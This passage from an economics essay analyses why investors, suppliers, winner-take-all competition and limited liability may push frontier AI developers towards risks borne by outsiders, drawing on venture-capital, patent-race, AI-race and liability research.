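| Monitor | 31.25 | 17.54 | 1 | 14.70 |
| Founder-friendly | 30.00 | 17.25 | 2 | 14.74 |
| Founder-friendly, with an early share sale | 30.00 | 14.79 | 2 | 17.20 |

(Small differences are due to rounding.) Private benefits are things like the founder's pleasure in running his own company, which he loses if a monitor steps in after a bad start. The monitor's help raises the average payout, but not by enough to make up for that loss. The early sale makes far more difference. After a good start, the investor pays the founder $2 million for shares worth that much on average, so the investor expects to lose nothing. The sale is worth about $2.5 million to the founder, because without it he would have nothing if the company then failed.

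The high-risk strategy in this example is also better for the company on average, and Broughman and Wansley deliberately concentrate on such cases. The bargain they describe mostly corrects a founder's excessive caution, whereas the earlier move from Careful to Fast benefited shareholders but made the whole company poorer. They give one example of a fund manager's option doing damage. Shareholders of Good Technology Corporation claimed in court that venture investors on its board had rejected a public listing because it would have earned them no share of the profits. The investors held out for a sale at a higher price but never got one.

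There is good evidence that venture investors monitor startups less than they used to. In 2002, they controlled 37.3% of startup boards after the Series A, usually the first large funding round. By 2017, they controlled 10.1%. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of startups replaced their founder as chief executive within 40 months, compared with about 15% within four years for startups first funded between 2004 and 2014.

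The evidence that investors demand risk-taking is mostly anecdotal. Reid Hoffman, a venture investor who cofounded LinkedIn, publicly advises founders to put speed ahead of efficiency, to launch products that embarrass them, and to "let fires burn", meaning to neglect dangers that do not yet threaten the company. When the chief executive of Zenefits, an insurance startup, planned to hire 20 salespeople, an investor on his board told him to hire five times as many. Zenefits also let unlicensed salespeople sell insurance until regulators began to investigate. Broughman and Wansley also cite companies that sell below cost to grow or drive out rivals, and companies that sell an illegal product hoping its popularity will change the law.

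They acknowledge that they cannot observe what investors advise in private, or which safer strategies a company could have chosen. They also set up their example so that the monitor and the founder-friendly investor would do almost equally well. Neglect explains some of their cases as well as the bargain does. The investors in FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that took billions of dollars from its customers and collapsed in 2022, had no seats on its board and failed to monitor it, but that does not show that they asked for the risks it took.

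Investors may also be lenient just because they are competing for popular deals or making smaller bets. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) describes investors who give many startups a little money and limited governance and abandon more of them, relying on early experiments to identify the promising ones. The smaller-bets explanation fits app companies better than frontier AI, where a single experiment can be very expensive.

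Broughman and Wansley conclude that people outside the bargain, and society at large, bear risks without compensation. This part of their argument matters most for AI, but the worked example cannot establish it because it includes only a founder and his investors. The conclusion holds if the strategy with the best chance of an enormous success is also the one that endangers outsiders, which has to be shown case by case. Employees and lenders who see the danger coming can at least ask for better terms, but a stranger hurt by an AI model has no agreement to renegotiate.

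### What limits investors' appetite for risk

Venture investors usually provide enough money for 12 to 24 months and then decide whether to continue. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, describe this as a way to learn about new technologies whose potential nobody can judge at the start. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 10% chance of being worth 800, for an average of 80. Funding all of it upfront would lose 20 on average. But if spending the first 10 reveals whether the project will work, the investor has to spend the other 90 only one time in ten. The investor then spends 19 on average for something worth 80 on average.

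Funding a company in stages stops bad gambles early, but it also makes more long shots worth starting. It protects outsiders only if the test at each stage reveals a danger to them before any harm occurs. Investors deciding whether to fund a larger AI model may look at sales and test scores and learn nothing about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Milestones can also encourage gambling, because a founder who is about to miss one may lose his funding whether he misses it by a little or a lot.

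Founders talk to one another, so an investor who removes them may lose the next promising deal. That risk makes the unwritten bargain believable. But investors also need a good reputation with the pension funds and universities that finance them, and a manager whose companies end in scandal may struggle to raise another fund.

Late investors can hope for only a smaller multiple of their money from an extreme success. Someone who buys into a startup valued at $10 million can imagine a thousandfold return. For those who bought into Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, even a hundredfold return would require the company to be worth about $97 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output. They are presumably counting on a likely but moderate gain, so they have less reason than the first investors to back a gamble. They may not monitor the company any better, though. Broughman and Wansley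 note that some late-stage investors, such as DST, which bought into Facebook early, choose not to take board seats.

### Who funds frontier developers now

Venture funds supply only a small part of the money the largest AI developers now raise. Menlo Ventures' investment was less than 1% of what Anthropic had raised by June 2026, before the listing.

| Type of investor | Examples | What it probably wants |
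| --- | --- | --- |
| Venture funds | Menlo and Spark in Anthropic, Khosla and Thrive in OpenAI | A large gain within about ten years |
| Cloud and chip companies | Amazon and Google in Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia in OpenAI | A valuable stake and a large customer |
| Sovereign funds | Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority in Anthropic, Abu Dhabi's MGX in OpenAI | Long-term returns, and sometimes access to AI for their own country |
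| Public shareholders | Owners of Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX shares | A higher share price |

Sovereign funds and most public shareholders are at least as diversified as a venture fund's investors, so they can tolerate the failure of one developer. Many also own shares in its competitors. An index fund that holds Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic gains little if one of them merely takes customers from another.

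An investor's main source of influence over a company is usually the threat to withhold the next round of funding. That threat matters little to Anthropic for now, because its cash in June and the proceeds from its November share sales total about $250 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since. Its founders also control most of the votes. OpenAI is still private and expects to spend heavily on computing, so it probably has to give more weight to what new investors want.

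When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the company's investors behaved much as Broughman and Wansley would predict. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered him and his colleagues jobs. He was back within five days, and a planned sale of employees' shares, led by Thrive, then went ahead. That looks like job security, a soft landing and early liquidity. But the investors had a simpler reason to act, because most of the staff had threatened to follow him out. The board had also accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of taking too little or too much risk, so the episode is better evidence of investors' loyalty to founders than of their taste for risk.

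### What early backers have gained

Menlo's stake in Anthropic was worth about 14 times what it had invested. Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.6 billion by the end of September 2025, and a month later it valued its stake of about 27% at roughly $135 billion, nearly 12 times as much. Neither multiple is extraordinary. In data from one large investor in venture funds, cited by Broughman and Wansley, the best investment in a successful fund returned about 20 times its cost, and the best in a top fund about 70 times. Menlo and Microsoft both invested large sums, and Menlo's multiple averages early purchases with later, more expensive ones.

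The first backers did better if they kept their shares. Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May 2023, when press reports valued Anthropic at about $4 billion. The company is now worth more than 350 times that, although Spark's return is lower because Anthropic has since issued new shares. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic before FTX collapsed, and its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake, about 8% of the company, for roughly $1.3 billion in 2024. Even if later share issues had halved that percentage, the stake would be worth around $60 billion today.

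Success on this scale changes a fund's incentives. Suppose a fund put 1 into each of 100 companies, and one is now worth 900 while the other 99 are worth 100 together. Nine tenths of the fund's value is in one company, so the fund is hardly diversified. The manager's share of profits is like a call option far above its strike, so it rises almost in a straight line with the value of that company. The manager stands to lose 180 if the company fails, and may be as anxious to protect it as the founder is. Early backers of Anthropic who still hold their shares are probably in this position, but a new fund trying to find the next Anthropic is not.

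### Whether suppliers want variance or volume

Cloud and chip companies can earn money from a developer through both their shares in it and their sales to it. Suppose a supplier owns 10% of a developer and makes a 30% profit on everything the developer buys from it. The developer can follow a steady plan, take a gamble with equal odds, or buy far more computing power than it can use profitably.

| Plan | Developer's value | Purchases | Supplier's stake | Supplier's profit on sales | Supplier's total |
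| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 100 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Gamble | 0 or 220 | 20 or 110 | 11 on average | 19.5 on average | 30.5 on average |
| Buy more | 90 | 150 | 9 | 45 | 54 |

The gamble has the highest average value for the developer's shareholders, but the supplier likes it least, because the developer will stop ordering if it fails and can use only a limited amount if it succeeds. The supplier prefers the plan with the most purchases, even though that plan makes the developer less valuable.

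Some financing terms do reward volume, such as those of Amazon's milestone loans to Anthropic. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The following month, AMD, a rival chip company, gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI earns as it buys AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets.

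Suppliers differ in how much they gain from a developer's orders compared with its value. If Amazon made 30% on the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with it, its profit would be $33 billion over about a decade. Amazon would lose as much if Anthropic's share price fell by about a fifth, so it has more to gain from Anthropic's value than from its orders. At the same margin, Microsoft would make $75 billion on the $250 billion of purchases that OpenAI has promised, which is more than half of what Microsoft's stake was worth when they agreed the deal. Broadcom, which has large equipment leases to Anthropic, probably cares mostly about the volume of business.

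A supplier's desire to sell more computing power can still raise the danger to the public if developers use the extra power to train larger models and release them before understanding them. But that desire gives the supplier no reason to want a reckless launch that doesn't increase its sales. It also gives the supplier some reason to fear one, because a serious accident could lead regulators to halt training and leave its data centres idle.

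## Measure how far the market rewards only the winner

A developer with no debt and no venture investors can still gain from a gamble if only the winner in its market makes money. Suppose a rival's product will score 10 on whatever customers care about. Under a careful plan, the developer's product would certainly score 9. Under a risky plan, it would have a 40% chance of scoring 12 and would otherwise score 0.

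| Plan | Average score | Average income if only the winner earns 100 | Average income if each point earns 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 9 | 0 | 45 |
| Risky | 4.8 | 40 | 24 |

The risky plan produces a much worse product on average. It still pays better in the winner-only market, because the careful plan is certain to lose and a loser earns nothing whether it trails by 1 point or 10.

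Most markets lie between these two. Let w be the fraction of income that depends on winning, with the rest paid by the point. The careful plan then earns 45(1 − w) and the risky plan earns 40w + 24(1 − w), so the risky plan earns more once w is above 21/61, or about 34%. A market that pays mostly for quality can therefore still reward a developer for choosing the worse plan.

A company that is ahead has the opposite incentive. If the careful plan scored 11, it would win 100 for certain, and the risky plan would cut the average winnings to 40. The same holds when outcomes follow a bell curve. If a product's score has mean m and standard deviation σ, its chance of beating a rival that scores 10 is N((m − 10)/σ), where N is the function from the Black–Scholes formula. With a mean of 9, raising σ from 1 to 3 lifts the chance of winning from 16% to 37%. With a mean of 11, the same change lowers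 it from 84% to 63%. The trailing company would even accept a lower mean to get the wider spread, since with σ at 3 its mean could fall to 7 before its chance of winning dropped back to 16%.

A winner-only prize therefore works like the revenue targets in Anthropic's funding agreements, except that a rival sets the target.

### Patent races and the choice of variance

Economists first studied such prizes as patent races, in which the first company to make a discovery gets the patent and the others get nothing. Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) ask how competition affects spending on research and the date of discovery. In Loury's version, a company's spending buys it a rate of discovery h. If the patent is worth V, the interest rate is r, and all the companies' rates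 add up to H, the company's average prize in today's money is

V × h/(H + r)

Suppose two companies are racing for a patent worth 100, each has a 0.2 rate of success per year, and the interest rate is 5%. The patent is then worth 44.4 to each company on average, after discounting. If one company doubles its rate, its average rises by 17.1, but the total for both rises by only 3.4, because its rival loses 13.7. Each company therefore has a reason to spend more on speed than the two would choose together.

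Several papers in the 1980s studied how competition affects the risk of research projects, rather than their speed. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) models competing companies choosing among projects that differ in risk. *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?* (Klette and de Meza, 1986) argues that patent races tend to push companies towards risky projects, contrary to the common worry that markets take too little risk. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) adds that rivals tend to choose projects that are too similar.

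Some of this risk-taking is good for everyone else. In the opening example, customers can buy whichever product is better. If the developer is careful, customers get the rival's 10. If it gambles, they have a 40% chance of getting 12 and otherwise get 10, which averages 10.8. Customers benefit from the gamble because they can ignore a failed product. That stops being true when a failed product harms people who never bought it, but nothing in the patent-race papers makes the risky project dangerous.

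Luís Cabral's *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (2003) finds conditions under which, in a race over time, the leader plays safe and the laggard gambles. *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) reaches a similar result for two patient players whose choices change the spread of outcomes but not the average. Each takes risks when far enough behind and plays safe when far enough ahead. Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both gamble while they are close, so that one of them soon pulls away. A close race can therefore be riskier than one with a clear leader.

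Weightlifting is a good field test because lifters announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so a researcher can measure how much risk a lifter chose separately from how well he performed. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero used this to study professional competitions in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012). Lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk. Leaders took less, as the theory predicts, but so did lifters far down the ranking, whose hopeless position seems to have discouraged them from gambling. Competitors near the top also failed more often than their ability would suggest. If AI developers behave the same way, close followers who think they can still win will take the most risk.

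### What a shared disaster adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

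A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, is the part of the prize that only the winner receives. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

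s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that is more than 1.

If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the result depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two. The second team could overtake the leader by cutting its safety to Δ below the leader's, but this isn't worth the danger as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. A leader with a bigger lead can therefore be safer without being overtaken. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

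| Winner-only part of the prize (e) | Teams | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities known to all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |

Both versions of the model give full safety when there is no winner-only prize, so the prize starts the race, though the shared disaster can make the race worse. If a disaster harmed only the team that caused it, and the losers kept their 1 − e, losing would be more attractive. With capabilities unknown, the teams would then choose s = 1 − e + μ/n. For five teams with e at 0.5, the chance of disaster would be 30% instead of 60%. At e = 1 the change would make no difference, because losers get nothing either way.

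### Racing for something that is worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence). In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a critical market size, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

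Some invented numbers show how the two parts work together. Suppose a rival will build AGI anyway, with a 50% chance of a disaster in which everyone loses 100. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 60. The winner's average payoff is then 30 − 50 = −20. A company that stays out still loses 50 on average. It does better to join if it has an even chance of winning, because its average payoff is then 15 − 50 = −35.

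The race depends on both the prize and the shared hazard. Without the prize, joining is no better than staying out. If the disaster hurts only the winner, the company loses 10 on average by joining and nothing by staying out, so it stays out.

It also depends on the company believing that joining adds little to the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this assumption explicit, arguing that waiting has no value as a hedge if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first. In the example, the company would stay out if its entry raised the chance of disaster from 50% to more than about 62%. An executive who says the technology is coming anyway is in effect claiming that his company adds less to the danger than some such limit.

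### How much of the haste comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on the two forces. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe that starts at any lab wipes out the value of all three. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

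Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. (A total hazard of 1% means roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe.)

With Gan's numbers, a lab would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least about 8.3%. Of that threshold, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it creates, and the remaining 7.5 from competition for the prize. Labs that followed a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

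The chance of catastrophe depends on the two forces as follows.

| Do labs compete for the prize? | Does each lab count all the hazard it creates? | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 33% |
| No | No | 12% |
| No | Yes | 6% |

Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6% if done first and 39% if done second, an average of 65%. The forces reinforce each other because a smaller prize is enough to make rushing worthwhile for a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger.

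These percentages come from assumptions, not from measurements of how labs behave. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and sets κ to the value that produces this result. This method attributes to the contest all the haste that the other forces can't explain. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the prize's average share drops from 65% to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

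The model is more useful for estimating how the chance of catastrophe changes as a market becomes more or less winner-take-all. At Gan's κ, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. That chance would fall to 49% if a head start mattered half as much and rise to 81% if it mattered twice as much. One lab slowing to the pace of the common rule would reduce the chance less, to 57%, because its rivals would slow only partly. This gives some support to developers who say they will not slow down alone.

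### A race without a winner's prize

Companies can also race when nobody wins outright. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that earn profits continuously. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Once the more capable company passes a safety threshold, a disaster can end both companies' profits. The threshold rises at speed g, and the companies can advance at any speed up to 1.

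The outcome depends on the hazard λ that the companies would face if they raced. (If the hazard changes along the way, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Pacing means staying level with the safety threshold.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and perpetual racing is not.

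With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the companies race because growth is worth the danger to them, and they would also race if they decided jointly. Between 0.5 and 1, both would earn more if both paced, but neither can gain by slowing down against a rival that always races. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where λ is 0.9, a leader that slows down until such a rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it kept racing. The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because one company's progress reduces the other's profits.

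A race between companies is weak evidence on its own that a market is winner-take-all, so it lends little support to the larger claim about convex payoffs. Two companies whose profits rise gradually could also race.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, and knowing more about rivals usually makes them less careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other and respond, and a long delay before a rival's new capabilities become visible makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic, because frontier developers release models repeatedly and follow each other's releases closely.

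In Fudenberg and Koh's cautious equilibrium, a company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar case for two states competing to build superintelligence. The leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the other races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain. Both cases resemble Cabral's, in which leaders play safe and laggards are reckless.

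But companies in Cabral's model choose between narrow and wide spreads of quality, while those in the AI models choose how fast to go or how much safety to give up. The AI models assume that the choice which helps a company win also endangers everyone. This is the third link in the claim about convex payoffs, and the models show what follows if it is true but can't confirm it.

### Experiments with players who fall behind

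People in laboratory tournaments often take more risk when their chance of winning is low or the contest is closer to winner-take-all, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). In the paper's own experiment, 338 people played a game about building AI. Two players repeatedly choose between Safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds, and after that each round has a 20% chance of being the last.

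In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), the player who is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players split it. Choosing Unsafe also earns a player 1.4 more than choosing Safe in every round. The winner, unlike the loser, risks losing all earnings to a setback. The probability of a setback is the fraction of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

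The winner takes the whole prize of 100, so even a tiny lead is valuable. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the average, and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe earns 9 from the rounds and 50 from the tied prize, or 59 in total. If he plays Unsafe once, he wins by half a step unless he has a setback. Even at the highest risk setting, the chance of a setback is only 10%, and he earns about 99 on average. If the players instead divided the 100 in proportion to their progress, playing Unsafe once would earn him about 56, less than the 59 he would get by always playing Safe.

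Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The results about falling behind come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions.

The strongest pattern in that analysis is imitation. A player's odds of playing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The effect of position is less certain. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.11) when the analysis ignored first-round choices. When a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients imply that a larger lead slightly raised the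 odds of playing Unsafe again. The paper's title therefore overstates its results.

The experiment also can't show that the prize caused players to choose Unsafe, because the prize was the same for every pair. A player who expects to lose has another reason to choose Unsafe, since it pays more each round and the setback doesn't affect him. A developer that is falling behind would still be harmed by a disaster that affects everyone.

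Pham and colleagues ran the same game with seven language models as players and found no common pattern. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play reacted differently to being ahead or behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their moves are poor evidence about strategy.

### How far AI is such a market

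In a winner-take-all market, the leader earns nearly all the profit, even if its lead is small. Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that the AI market doesn't work this way. Anthropic warned investors that differences between advanced models may narrow, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The Chinese company Moonshot sells an open model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor Google has held the lead for long.

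Prices have also fallen quickly. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, two months after OpenAI had cut prices fivefold, and Morningstar's figures show the price of processing text falling from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. Part of that drop probably reflects cheaper computing rather than competition. Total spending on AI can still grow as prices fall. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan argued that even a 90% price cut would not shrink it while usage keeps growing at its current pace.

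The most recent market shares come from Vercel, a platform for software developers. Open models handled more than half of the text on the platform in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers evidently use cheap models for a lot of work and still pay much more for the ones they consider best. Spending therefore looks closer to winner-take-all than traffic does, although Vercel's customers are only one part of the market. Anthropic also made an operating loss in the third quarter, so its large share of spending on the platform did not mean it was profitable.

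A market may reward only the winner even if the lead changes often. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This suggests a series of short contests, each of which may reward the best model heavily for a few months. A developer that loses one contest can compete in the next, so less depends on any single gamble, and the developer has a reason to avoid risks that could put it out of business. Counting how often the top place changes on a model capability index, such as Epoch AI's, would show how long a lead lasts but not how much it earns.

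If models were interchangeable, the winner would earn less, but the payoff would still not be linear. Suppose customers value each product at its score and the products cost nothing to run. If the rival's product scores 10, competition drives the rival's price to zero, and the developer can charge only for the points by which its own product leads. A product that scores 9 earns nothing, and one that scores 12 earns 2 per customer. The careful plan therefore earns 0, and the risky plan earns 0.8 on average. The developer has something like a call option on quality, with the rival's score as the strike. When open models catch up four months later, the strike rises and the option loses its value.

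The cost of staying in the race, by contrast, limits how many developers can survive. Suppose customers will pay developers a total of 100 a year beyond the cost of running the models. If keeping up with the frontier costs each developer 30 a year, the market can support three. If it costs 60, the market can support only one. Few companies could take on computing commitments as large as Anthropic's, but Google and Meta can use their advertising income to stay in. High costs will probably leave a handful of developers, and most of those could still earn something.

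The best argument for a single winner is that a small lead in time could become an enormous lead in capability if AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI. Gan's scenario starts with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab takes about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish. A rival four months behind would still be in the first half when the leader finished.

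That lead would be permanent only if rivals could no longer copy the leader's methods, buy access to its models or hire its staff, and if governments let the leader keep its advantage. Gan's speeds are also assumptions, because no one has yet observed such a period. On the present evidence, the AI market rewards several developers and leads are short-lived. The case for a winner-take-all market depends on a stage that AI has not reached.

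### What developers believe about the prize

A developer acts on the market it expects, so w in the opening example can also stand for the probability that a developer gives to a winner-only market. A developer that puts this probability at 35% should take the risky plan, even if it thinks the market is more likely to pay by the point.

A larger prize needs less belief. If the winner would earn 2,000 instead of 100, the gamble pays for anyone who puts the probability of a winner-only market above about 2.6%. Falling prices and short leads could persuade him that such a market is unlikely and still leave him above that figure. (This counts only his income. A disaster that he expected to share in would push the other way.)

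Some developers may believe the prize is much larger than that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests treating them as rational people who think winning the race to AGI is "tantamount to deciding the fate of humanity". It also argues that fierce competition leads companies to invest in preventing many ordinary accidents, since reliable products sell, but to neglect research on catastrophic risks. If that is right, customers' demand for safe products protects the public mainly against failures customers can see.

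Sam Altman said OpenAI was ending its cap on returns because there would be many AGI companies, which counts against the idea that the market rewards only the winner. But that reason also suited a company that wanted more investment, so it is weak evidence of what he privately thought.

A board member can learn more from a company's plans than from its public statements. Its internal forecasts should show what it expects to earn if it finishes second, and a figure near zero shows that the company believes only the winner will be rewarded. The board member should then find out whether the executives think they are ahead, because that belief gives them a reason to protect a lead, but to gamble if they think a rival is about to release something better.

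## Find who bears the largest losses

If a developer takes a risk to win a market and harms strangers, those strangers can sue for damages, but a court can take only what the company has. A company that owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause is judgment-proof, so its owners don't pay for all of that harm.

### Harm larger than the company

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person who owns $30,000. An accident that makes him liable for $100,000 costs him no more than one that makes him liable for $30,000, because either takes everything he has.

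Suppose a company worth 100 has no debt. A new product would add 6 to its value for certain, but it carries a 1% risk of doing 2,000 of harm to strangers, and the law holds the company liable for all of it. The company can pay at most 106, so its expected payment is 1.06, and the launch makes its owners 4.94 richer on average. The expected harm is 20, so society loses 14 on average. The owners would prefer not to launch only if the company were worth more than 594.

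The value of this debt-free company's shares is linear in the company's value before damages but convex in the harm it does, because the owners' losses stop growing once the harm reaches 106. If the product were certain to do 20 of harm, the owners would pay for all of it and end up 14 worse off. A 1% chance of 2,000 of harm has the same average harm but costs them only 1.06 on average.

According to Shavell, companies start activities that do more harm than good, and they take too little care over the ones they start. Suppose a safety test costs 1 and halves the risk. The test prevents 10 in expected harm but saves the company only 0.53, so the company skips it.

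The second effect is weaker under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts regarded the test as reasonable care, running it would free the company from liability. The test would then save the company 1.06 and cost 1, so the company would run it. But it would still launch the product, and society would still lose 5.

Both calculations assume that the victims can prove their case. If they had an even chance of doing so, the expected liability in the first example would fall from 1.06 to 0.53. The law is unsettled for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic's prospectus says it is unclear whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. The uncertainty could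 also hurt Anthropic, which warned that courts might not enforce the limits on liability in its contracts.

Anthropic is rich enough to pay for most accidents, but not for the largest catastrophes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at about $125 billion and cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so its shareholders could in principle bear the whole cost of a disaster like Katrina. In a disaster on the scale of the pandemic, they would lose their entire stake, which equals only about 9% of the harm. A shortcut that created a 1% chance of such a disaster would cost them at most $15 billion on average, so they would profit from it if it were worth $20 billion to the company, even though the expected harm would be $160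 billion.

The victims would probably recover much less than the shareholders lost. Most of the share price reflects profits that Anthropic has yet to earn, and might never earn after a disaster of that size. The company had about $250 billion in cash after the listing, and its suppliers would have claims on that money too.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus describes harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. A prospectus is meant to tell investors about risks to the company. But an analyst who adds up the losses it describes will count a pandemic-sized disaster as a loss of $1.5 trillion and leave out the losses to everyone other than Anthropic and its investors.

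### What polluters did

Other industries have been able to cause more damage than they could pay for, and economists have studied what happened when the law changed.

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examines hazards that make people ill long after exposure. The damages can be very large, and the delay gives a company many ways to avoid paying them. One is to hand the dangerous task to a small separate firm, which owns little and may have closed by the time anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that handing off dangerous work in this way may be a significant problem.

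The entry of small firms is only indirect evidence that firms are trying to escape damages, because stricter liability can also attract new firms by changing prices and costs. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental pollution releases across American states that introduced strict liability at different times. Strict liability makes a polluter pay even if it took reasonable care. It reduced the number and severity of releases in the analysis that allowed for the possibility that releases had influenced the law. Small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow in response.

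*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) provides a cleaner test. American companies often own polluting plants through subsidiaries, and federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's cleanup. In 1998 the Supreme Court settled the question in *United States v. Bestfoods*, overruling the courts that had held parents liable more readily. Parents in those regions gained protection that parents elsewhere already had. Akey and Appel compared how the two groups changed after the decision and found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection.

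Production did not change, and the plants polluted more because they spent less on preventing pollution. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, puts the fall in production-related pollution control at 15% to 17%. According to Akey and Appel, the increase in emissions was driven by the least solvent subsidiaries, where the theory predicts the largest effect. The paper also connects the differences between companies to the convexity that comes from insolvency and from executives' pay. That makes it the closest evidence from another industry that convex payoffs lead companies to harm outsiders, although it concerns routine emissions and the average effect was modest.

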